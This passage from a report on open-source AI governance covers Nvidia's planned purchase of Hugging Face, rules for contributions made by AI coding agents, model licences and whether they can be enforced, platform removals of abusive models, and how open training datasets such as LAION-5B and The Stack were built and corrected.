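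Companies usually give a more public-spirited account. In July 2026 Huang shared a letter in which 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, they argued that such models widen access, encourage competition and give businesses more control over the technology. This account and the critics' can both be true, because a chip maker can profit from open models that are also useful to a hospital or a university. It is harder to say what happens when those interests diverge.

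*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne et al., 2024) uses records of code changes to study how rival companies worked together on TensorFlow, Hugging Face's Transformers library, and PyTorch before Meta donated it. In all three projects, the company that owned the project made about 80% of the code changes that came from companies. Competitors did collaborate, sometimes to make the software run well on their own hardware, but they had to accept the owner's power to change the project's licence or direction.

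In *Igniting Innovation* (2024), Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle found that after Meta donated PyTorch, Meta contributed less to it and chip makers contributed more, while companies that mainly use the toolkit did not increase their contributions. Neutral ownership therefore seems to have encouraged investment mostly from firms that sell products that depend on PyTorch. Smaller users gained protection from a sudden change of terms but little influence over decisions.

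Funding creates a similar dependence even where a project publishes everything. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia committed $77 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science. The funding doesn't give Nvidia a right to approve Ai2's releases, but Ai2 would find it hard to replace half of such a budget, and formal decision rights reflect little of that pressure.

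### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face became known as neutral without having a foundation's legal structure. It is a private company, and three of Nvidia's competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, invested in its most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Its neutrality was a business policy, and its owners could change that policy or sell the company.

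In 2025 Hugging Face's founders turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. It would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and they wanted to keep the platform independent, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026). A year later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a deal, according to Euronews (2026). The $12.93 billion agreement followed on 3 September 2026. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, with up to $1 billion set aside to retain employees.

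The purchase makes commercial sense for Nvidia. Nusca (2026), in *It's official*, points to open-weight models as a source of future revenue while some of Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips. Hugging Face would also connect Nvidia directly to millions of developers who have not yet decided where to run their models.

In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and continue to support models "from every model builder". He said developers would be free to choose their models, software, cloud services and processors, and would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it.

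Only some of Nvidia's promises appear in the document it filed with the US financial regulator, according to *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on Inside the Suits, a small website that tracks corporate commitments. The filing reportedly includes commitments to keep the platform open, let people upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and support other chip makers. It reportedly omits the promise not to require Nvidia hardware, which Huang made both on his own social media account and on Nvidia's blog.

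The larger gap is that Huang made no commitment about ranking, search or default routing. The platform has so many models that most people find one through search results or a list of popular models. Nvidia could change the ranking formula to direct attention to its own models, or to models that run best on its chips, while keeping every competing model available to download and breaking none of its promises.

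Defaults could have a similar effect when users run a model through Hugging Face without choosing a supplier of computing power. A rule that sent each request to the fastest supplier would treat all companies alike, but it could still send most of the work to Nvidia chips, because developers optimise most open models for those chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites commenters who worried that Nvidia could make models on the platform run fastest on its own hardware.

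However, Nvidia may have a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face neutral. Michael Monaghan of the investment firm Founder ETFs said in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that keeping the platform open to all hardware "preserves its neutrality and retains the developers". If Nvidia pushed its own products too openly, developers might leave and reduce the value of what it had bought. This risk should deter obvious discrimination, such as blocking models built for AMD chips, but is less likely to deter small changes to rankings, which users might not notice. Moving elsewhere is also hard because much software downloads models from Hugging Face automatically.

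The US Justice Department is examining this question. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed the news on 28 October. The Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, cites two unnamed people who said officials had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia's sales practices, investments and acquisitions, including its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised continued open access in that case too.

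The department routinely makes such inquiries about proposed mergers, and it may take no action. Competition authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, France, South Korea and China had made inquiries about Nvidia by the end of 2025, but Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, judged that these efforts had largely stalled. France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, called the Hugging Face deal a "wake-up call", according to Jon Peddie Research. Neither the European Commission nor the UK's competition authority appears to have opened a formal review of the deal by early December.

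Events in November showed how much the promises depend on individuals. Huang, who had made the hardware promise, resigned on 11 November, and Mint reported doubts about whether a new leader would continue his support for open models. Delangue said Hugging Face would keep working on open AI regardless. Nvidia's board then voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, according to StartupCafe's *Jensen Huang revine la vârful Nvidia*, and he returned to work on 1 December after almost three weeks without a position at the company.

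On 4 December the companies still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) adds that the platform would not prioritise Nvidia hardware over competing chips. That goes further than Huang's announcement and would fill part of the gap if Nvidia put it into an enforceable agreement. Outsiders would still find it very difficult to tell whether Nvidia was complying unless they knew how the rankings and defaults work.

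### Rules for contributions made by AI agents

Open projects assigned decision rights on the assumption that writing a useful change takes some effort. Coding agents, which can read a repository, write code, run tests and prepare a pull request, have greatly reduced that effort, but they haven't reduced the work of checking the result as much. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that maintainers now face more contributions than they can properly assess, often without knowing who tested the code or who will answer for it.

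Open-source projects have set different rules for contributions made with AI tools. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in April 2024, and QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, adopted a similar ban in 2025. Fedora, another version of Linux, accepts AI assistance but expects contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. The Linux kernel's guidance allows only humans to add the sign-off certifying that contributors have the right to submit their code.

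A ban on AI-generated code is difficult to enforce because maintainers often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code. Disclosure rules also depend on contributors' honesty, and contributors may have a reason to hide their use of AI if they expect reviewers to treat it with suspicion. Making a named person responsible for the code is more practical because maintainers do not need to know how it was written, but they still have to find the mistakes.

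Gao and colleagues examined 50 GitHub repositories, with over 23,000 pull requests and nearly 20,000 reported issues. Many had general rules for contributors, and some had instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md. These files help an agent build and test the software, but they do not necessarily specify what evidence a maintainer should demand before accepting its work. None of the repositories had a project-wide system setting out the risks of agent-made changes, the evidence contributors must provide and who makes the final decision.

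The researchers propose that each project keep such rules in a file that both people and agents can read. A project might, for example, classify documentation changes as low risk and security code changes as high risk, and require more tests and a human's confirmation before high-risk changes go to review. In a trial, 15 reviewers identified the correct risk category in 37 of 38 cases when they had materials based on the file, and in 15 of 37 cases without them. Another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 contributions under the system, and 41 of the resulting packages met all its formatting requirements.

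The trial tested whether reviewers could recognise a contribution's status under the project's rules, but not whether they accepted faulty code less often, which most maintainers would want to know. An agent can also fill in a longer form easily, so the maintainer still has to check that the evidence in it is true.

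## Licences, gated access and platform rules

Maintainers can reject a bad contribution to a project, but they have no such power over people who download the finished model. To influence how those people use it, developers can attach a licence or require them to accept terms before downloading. The hosting platform can also refuse to carry models that break its rules. How well these measures work depends on whether someone notices a breach and can act on it.

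### What the main licences require

Permissive licences allow any use and require only that people keep the licence text and authorship notices with the copies they share. Use-restricted licences, often called Responsible AI Licences or RAILs, add a list of forbidden uses. Some companies write licences that limit who may use a model commercially, and Meta's Llama licence is the best-known example.

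| Licence | Forbidden uses | Excluded users | What must accompany shared copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | None | Licence text and copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | None | None | Licence text, notices and a statement of changes |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | None | None | Licence text and notices of origin |
| BLOOM's RAIL | A list that includes defamation and harassment | None | The use restrictions |
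| Llama 4 | A list that includes spam and impersonation | Companies with over 700 million monthly users, unless Meta agrees; for some models, people and companies based in the EU | Licence text, a notice and the words "Built with Llama" |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences, and neither mentions model weights. The Linux Foundation developed OpenMDW with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others so that one short licence could cover everything in a model release. In *For Approval*, the application he sent to the Open Source Initiative for the foundation in August, Dolan (2026) explains that academic researchers had struggled to work out which licence to use for each part. OpenMDW grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law and places no conditions on a model's outputs. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May, and by August Nvidia had applied it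 to 19 models.

OpenMDW has one unusual condition, which ends the licence for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a similar suit. A company that had built its products on the model would lose far more by suing than a novelist who found her books in the training data. The licence also makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights, so it doesn't assure them that the training data was lawful.

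Researchers first proposed Responsible AI Licences in 2018, and BigScience brought them to wide attention when it released BLOOM under one in 2022. The image generator Stable Diffusion also used one. These licences typically require anyone who shares the model or a derivative to pass on the restrictions on its use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences with use restrictions by the end of 2023.

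In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They found use restrictions on 12.1% of the licensed models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. They counted the Llama licences as use-restricted, although these also contain commercial limits.

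Meta introduced the limit of 700 million monthly users with Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. In Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, the limit applies to user numbers in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that grows past it later can keep using that version. Llama 2's licence also banned people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), the Llama 4 terms require anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name. This makes the model's origin visible, and a similar rule would have helped the customers who did not know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

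The most popular models are divided between these approaches. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026. Of the 40 that weren't closed, half met the G7's "Open Weights" label and half met only "Weights Available", the label for models whose licences restrict use.

### Who could sue

A developer can try to enforce a licence through copyright or through contract. Copyright is the stronger basis because it applies to anyone who copies a protected work, even if they never agreed to the licence. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) cite two successful cases in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the terms of an open-source licence as enforceable copyright conditions. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeals court awarded substantial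 damages against a company that had broken an open-source licence. Both cases concerned ordinary software written by people.

Copyright may not protect model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright requires a human author and that weights are probably functional objects, which it doesn't cover. If they are right, developers may have to rely on contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and someone who gets a copy from another person may never have seen the terms. A lack of copyright would weaken permissive licences too, since people don't need a copyright licence for something that copyright doesn't protect.

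Whichever law applies, the developer usually holds the right to enforce the licence. The victim of a harassment campaign is not a party to the licence of the model that generated the messages, and would normally need a different legal claim.

A developer can also undermine a restriction by pairing it with the wrong licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights for any purpose and lists all the conditions for redistribution. A separate use policy contradicts that grant, and the licence will often override the policy. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in their documentation.

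### Following one restriction downstream

Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid people to generate sexually explicit content and require anyone who shares Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the terms. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Gemma to write short stories and uploads the result to Hugging Face. She selects Apache 2.0 as the licence because she has seen it on many other models, and leaves out Google's terms. She had no right to offer broader permissions than she received, but the next person sees only the Apache label, so the restriction can be lost at this first step.

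A start-up then builds a chat application on her model and publishes the application's code under the MIT licence. If it includes the weights in the download, it should pass on Google's terms, but it doesn't know about them. If its code fetches the model from Hugging Face, it may not be sharing the model at all. In either case, the application's users will learn of the restriction only if the start-up writes something similar into its own terms of service. Google could still take action against the hobbyist, who accepted its terms. Its contract claim against the start-up would be weaker, and it would have a copyright claim only if the weights qualify for protection.

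Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, measured how often licences change when models are fine-tuned. They mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences across 320,065 pairs of a model and its fine-tuned version. The licence had changed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes went from restrictive licences towards looser ones, and the Gemma terms changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

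In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a larger audit of the step the start-up took. They collected data on 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets, then searched GitHub for programs that load any of 9,112 popular models. They found such programs in 136,375 repositories. They could compare licences for 362,424 links between a model and a repository, and 35.5% of these conflicted under their rules. Only 0.4% of repositories that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind.

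The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must carry the terms of any AI-specific licence on the model it uses, and 85% of the conflicts they found involved a permissively licensed application without those terms. The rate fell to 1.1% under compatibility rules from an earlier study and to 3.2% under the European Commission's, though these rules were designed for conventional software and probably miss real conflicts.

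A repository's MIT licence normally covers the programmer's own code. A programmer whose code fetches a model from Hugging Face hasn't necessarily shared that model or claimed that it is under MIT. The audit is therefore good evidence that restrictions rarely reach application users, but weaker evidence that a third of these programmers broke the law.

Many developers don't meet even the light conditions of permissive licences. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications on GitHub. Well-known publishers did no better. Only seven of the 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations had both. Of 2,104 applications linked to models that had both, only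 121 included the copyright notice, although many may have fetched the model instead of copying it.

The cause may be the design of the two platforms. GitHub users expect to find a file called LICENSE, while Hugging Face asks uploaders to put a licence label in the model's description, and most uploaders seem to think that is enough. Few people who download a model labelled MIT are likely to be sued over a missing licence file, but a company that wants to prove it has permission may have only the label as evidence.

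Some licence conflicts are easy to correct once found. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, the application's developers could comply by choosing a different licence. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 12,180 repositories and 3,988 language models and found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains, using a broad definition that included missing licences. To test whether developers would act, they reported 60 conflicts to them. By the time the paper was published, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight.

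### Gated downloads and model cards

A gate shows people the terms before they download the files and records their agreement. This strengthens the developer's contract claim against anyone who downloads the model through it. The Swiss developers of Apertus release the weights of version 1.5 under Apache 2.0, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first accept a use policy. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they do not claim that their practices are legally sufficient. Apache 2.0 lets anyone republish the weights, and people can download those copies without passing through the gate.

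Gates can also impose conditions that the licence doesn't contain, so a hospital that checks only the licence label can miss them. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) compares the release terms of 45 medical models. Of these, 23 had no gate, and only 15 of those 23 also had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Prov-GigaPath carries an Apache 2.0 licence, but its access form limits it to research. The download terms for another model, CONCH, prohibit commercial use of any model trained on its outputs.

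A model card is a page where developers describe a model's abilities, limits and intended uses. It puts no obligation on the reader, but it is often the only place where someone downloading the model could learn about a risk or find a link to a use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 had a use policy. Three-quarters of the cards had some safety information, but often this was only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content and didn't say what the developer had tested. More popular models did not have more thorough cards.

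Information also disappears as people adapt models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggested that software had written them. To counter this loss, Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card listing the models a derivative came from, any other models whose outputs shaped its behaviour, and the known failures of its safety training. They would also rewrite Apache 2.0 for models and attach a use policy to it. Their case is strongest for the card, because a developer can fill it in without settling whether weights have copyright.

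### Content rules and removals

A platform can take down other people's copies of a model from its own servers, which the model's developer cannot do. Hugging Face was slow to write rules for using this power. Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the company had no public terms of service when it launched its hosting service, and that the first terms, from May 2021, contained little about content. It wrote broader and more detailed rules after a controversy over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan.

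Platforms don't always apply their rules evenly. In *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, 404 Media reported that the company had removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but left up similar ones of the US president. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the terms of separate software used to make the model, which ruled out "political purposes". The platform could enforce those terms without a lawsuit and choose when to do so.

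The clearest test of what a removal achieves began in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Many users had used them to make pornography of people without their consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem* reports that Civitai attributed the change partly to new regulations in the United States and Europe, and that it was also under pressure from payment processors.

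Users organised on Discord to save the models before they disappeared, then uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media counted about 5,000 (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* reported that the models were still available more than a week later.

In 2026 Transformer found more such tools on the platform, including some that targeted senior US politicians (*Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official and other senior US political figures*). Many were adapters, small add-on files that alter a larger model. Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, so it needed enforcement more than new rules. Sharing the images these tools produced was illegal in the United States and the United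 Kingdom, but neither country yet had a ban in force on distributing the tools.

Civitai's ban removed the models from the site where people usually found them, and some casual users may have given up. But the ban did not affect saved copies, and people uploaded these to Hugging Face, which was just as easy to use and failed to act. If Hugging Face had removed the models promptly, people would probably have moved them again, but to places that were harder to find.

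Removal can achieve more when the platform also runs the model. Hugging Face's Spaces let people use a model through a web browser, without downloading anything. In tests by the technology watchdog AI Forensics, seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a clothed woman in a photograph, according to a letter to the company published in July by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). If Hugging Face shuts down such a Space, its users lose a service that required no special equipment and very little skill, though a determined user can still run the underlying model elsewhere.

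### Are use restrictions worth having?

Supporters of use restrictions also give reasons for them that don't depend on lawsuits. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued that licences could be legally enforceable, and that they also let developers help define responsible use and show that computer scientists take responsibility for their inventions. A stated rule can also give a platform grounds to remove a model, or give a company's lawyers a reason to stop a project. Chae and colleagues expect use policies to shape what a community considers acceptable even where nobody can enforce them in court.

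Opponents think that licence restrictions burden honest users and that these benefits are small, since a licence is unlikely to deter someone who intends to commit fraud. In *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), the Linux Foundation objects to licences that exclude groups of users or kinds of use. The Open Source Initiative has long refused to approve such licences for software, because its definition forbids discrimination against any field of activity. Each new set of terms also makes it harder to combine models. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face, and a developer who merges two models or trains on a third may have to reconcile several of them.

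Supporters accept part of this criticism. McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses so that users don't have to interpret a different list for every model, with room for variation in fields such as medicine. Their online licence generator has 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones, and people used it to create 308 licences in its first 14 months. Standard clauses would make licences less work to read, but they wouldn't help anyone discover a breach. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a program uses a restricted model, but often cannot identify the program's purpose.

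The evidence suggests that restrictions work better on large, identifiable companies than on anonymous individuals. A company with 700 million users has lawyers who read licences, and Meta would probably notice if such a company built a major product on Llama without permission. Nobody monitors what a hobbyist's modified version generates on a home computer. A developer who worries mainly about misuse by individuals can object to it in the licence, but needs to deal with the danger before publishing the weights.

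## How open training datasets are built, documented and corrected

Developers can address some dangers before publishing a model by leaving hazardous text out of its training data. But most disputes about training data concern people whose work or private information was included without their knowledge. Builders of an open dataset have to choose sources, decide whether they may lawfully use them, filter out unwanted material, document the result, publish it and deal with complaints. The builders of the four datasets below differed widely on whose permission they needed.

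| Dataset | Contents | Size | Approach to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (BigScience) | Text in 46 human and 13 programming languages | 1.6 TB | Mixed, with under half of the component datasets available to outsiders |
| The Stack v1.2 (BigCode) | Program code from GitHub | 6.4 TB | Permissive licences, plus an opt-out for authors |
| LAION-5B (LAION) | Links to images, with captions | 5.85 billion links | No permission sought, removal on request |
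| Common Pile v0.1 (EleutherAI and partners) | Mostly English text, and code | 8 TB | Public domain or open licences only |

A terabyte (TB) of plain text is about a million long novels, so nobody can read any of these collections through.

### ROOTS and shared data governance

BigScience, the year-long workshop that produced BLOOM, wanted a multilingual dataset that was better documented than those behind earlier models. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes how four working groups handled governance, sourcing and preparation, privacy, and law. Participants held hackathons with local research communities, such as the African-language group Masakhane, and listed 252 sources in a shared catalogue. Sources that participants had chosen and documented supplied 62% of the final text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages.

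Native speakers helped to set the filters, because a rule that removes junk from English pages may delete good text in another language. The organisers built a tool that showed what each filter removed, so speakers could check whether it was deleting advertisements or ordinary sentences. Broad participation still didn't produce a balanced collection. Languages of Eurasia account for about 1,322 gigabytes and African languages for 0.4. Laurençon and colleagues disclosed that a software bug had also restricted the code collected from GitHub to a single family of licences, the GPL.

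BigScience's governance group also drew up a longer-term plan for sharing language data between institutions, which Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) set out in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*. A provider, such as a newspaper or an archive, would supply text to a host, preferably one nearby with similar laws. The host would store the text and let model developers use it under contract. Each contract would include the conditions of the one before it. A stewardship organisation would offer standard contracts and bring the parties together, but wouldn't sign the contracts itself.

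Under the plan, someone who found a private letter of theirs in the collection could ask the host to delete it, and the host would have to comply. Developers would have promised not to share their copies and could be required to download a fresh version after a fixed time, so the letter would eventually disappear from their machines too. The plan makes removal work by forbidding free copying, so the collection would not be open data in the usual sense.

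BigScience carried out only part of this plan. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BigScience can distribute only 223 of the 498 component datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. People who want the data must first commit to BigScience's ethical charter. The full plan needed a permanent organisation, which BigScience lacked.

The Open Source Initiative and the think tank Open Future have since taken up the idea of sharing data on conditions. In *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), they recommend a "data commons" approach, in which bodies such as trusts and cooperatives could manage data that is neither fully open nor fully closed.

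### The Stack and its opt-out

Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led BigCode, whose first dataset, The Stack, consists of code that programmers had published on GitHub. BigCode kept only repositories with permissive licences, reasoning that people who choose such a licence usually want others to reuse their work. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that many programmers chose their licences before language models could write code, so BigCode let programmers opt out.

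Programmers can enter their GitHub username in an online tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their repositories are in The Stack, BigCode's code dataset. A link then lets them send a removal request through GitHub in two clicks. Only a repository's owner may ask for its removal, so BigCode can validate the request automatically by matching the username. BigCode then leaves the code out of later versions. Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree to move to the latest usable version and to impose the same terms on people they share it with.

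Few people have opted out of BigCode's training datasets. BigCode received nine requests in the first round, which closed in October 2022, and removed 138 repositories, according to *SantaCoder* (2023). By the time it prepared the data for its StarCoder model in 2023, 44 people had opted out. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations for The Stack v2. Those repositories contained 22,066 files, about 0.003% of the 654 million files in the collection.

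Programmers who didn't opt out didn't necessarily consent. BigCode relied on public announcements, such as a post on X before it trained StarCoder2, and many programmers probably never heard about the opt-out tool. Hughes and colleagues report that members of BigCode also consulted 50 people in interviews and workshops, none of whom wanted to opt out. But BigCode found these people at a research institute and at events about open data and the internet, where people are likely to support sharing. Some programmers who opted out thought BigCode should have asked for permission first. Others thought it was unfair to use their code without payment, feared legal liability, or considered their code too poor to learn from.

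The opt-out also misses duplicates. A permissive licence lets anyone copy code into their own repository, and the original author can't ask for that copy to be removed. *StarCoder* (2023) lists this among the model's limitations.

BigCode also had problems with licences. In the first version of its dataset, it classed three licences as permissive even though they require people to share some modifications on the same terms. It removed the affected files after someone pointed this out, according to *The Stack* (2022). Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, but its list includes MIT and Apache 2.0, which both have one. As a partial remedy, BigCode provides a search tool that lets StarCoder's users check whether the model has reproduced someone's code and find out whose it was.

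BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to label names, passwords and other private information in 12,000 samples of code. It trained a detector on these labels and, before training StarCoder, masked the private information the detector found.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The volunteer-founded non-profit LAION built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION published links to the images and their captions, but users had to download the images themselves. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the dataset.

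*LAION-5B* (2022) describes the dataset's original complaints procedure. People could search the dataset for pictures of themselves and ask the website hosting a picture to delete it, which would leave a dead link in the dataset. They could also ask LAION to remove the link. This procedure put much of the work on the people affected. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, one of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible.

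In 2023 an outside party suspected that the dataset linked to images of child sexual abuse but couldn't get anyone to act. They approached David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, as he recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Because Thiel could not lawfully open the images to check them, he sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches, and Thiel then searched the dataset for similar entries and tested those too. For his report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), he also used exact fingerprints and automated classifiers.

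404 Media reported that the study found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so people who downloaded the images earlier might have received more.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. It then worked with Stanford, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material. The Canadian and British groups supplied fingerprints of more than 16 million known images and links. LAION had computed fingerprints for its own dataset in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It compared the two sets, so its staff didn't have to open any suspect links.

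In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that had matched its partners' lists, including the 1,008 that outside organisations had confirmed. LAION's match counts for each partner add up to 2,861, presumably because the lists overlapped, though LAION doesn't explain the difference. LAION also removed links reported by Human Rights Watch, which had sent it 399 that might expose children's private information.

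LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound because many were probably dead, but that bound covers only images its partners already knew about. Exact fingerprints stop matching when someone alters an image even slightly, and no list contains images that investigators haven't yet found. Thiel guessed that the true total might be two to five times what he had detected.

If LAION had removed only the links to illegal images, anyone could have compared the cleaned version with the old one to get a directory of those images. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million links that its filters had flagged as possibly unsafe. The 2,236 illegal links are now mixed in with roughly 29,000 times as many others, and owners of an old copy can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

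Other dataset builders have taken similar precautions. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) reports checking images from another web collection, CommonPool, against PhotoDNA and removing 92 matches. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a newer dataset built on Re-LAION-5B, so at least some researchers have moved to the cleaned version.

### The Common Pile and openly licensed text

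EleutherAI's first large dataset, the Pile, included copyrighted books and drew takedown demands under US copyright law. The group later joined the University of Toronto, Hugging Face and others to find out whether a good language model could learn entirely from text that is free to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes the resulting collection, which draws on 30 sources, including government documents, research papers, old books, wikis and code. The team excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

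The team spent much of its effort checking whether licence labels were true. Some are false because of what the team calls "license laundering", in which someone uploads another person's work under an open licence without the right to do so. The team left out sources whose labels it didn't trust and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. For web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices, then manually checked the 1,000 largest sites, because a notice might apply only to one photograph on a page. It also warns that an open licence on a dataset may cover only the compilation. FineWeb, a popular collection of web text, has such a licence, but the people who wrote the individual pages keep their copyright.

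Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes almost certainly remain. For example, they took their code from The Stack v2 and relied on its creators to identify the licences. They also accept that someone who chose an open licence years ago may not have had AI training in mind.

To compare datasets fairly, the researchers trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test, but did worse than the FineWeb model on most. They then trained two larger models with 7 billion weights each, both called Comma. The version trained on a trillion tokens beat older models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation, on more than half the tests. These older models included the first Llama. Comma did especially well on code and academic knowledge, and worse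 on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies.

Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues had far less text, and they repeated some sources up to 16 times for the version of Comma trained on two trillion tokens. Their results are good evidence that openly licensed text can replace ordinary web text at the scale of 2023 models, but there may not be enough of it to train a leading model today.

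### Documentation that people and software can read

Dataset builders often document their work with a list of questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018. The questions cover why someone made the dataset, whom it describes, how they collected it and who will maintain it. LAION-5B's creators answered such a list and recommended the dataset only for academic research. Datasheets, like model cards, are not binding, and companies trained commercial models on LAION-5B anyway.

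Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, records some of this information in a file that software can read. It extends the vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines, adding fields for a dataset's licence, files and internal structure. A separate extension covers how people collected and labelled the data and whether it contains personal information. Hugging Face automatically produces basic Croissant files for many of its datasets. A program can use the file to load the data correctly or to reject datasets without a suitable licence, but it can't detect a false licence label.

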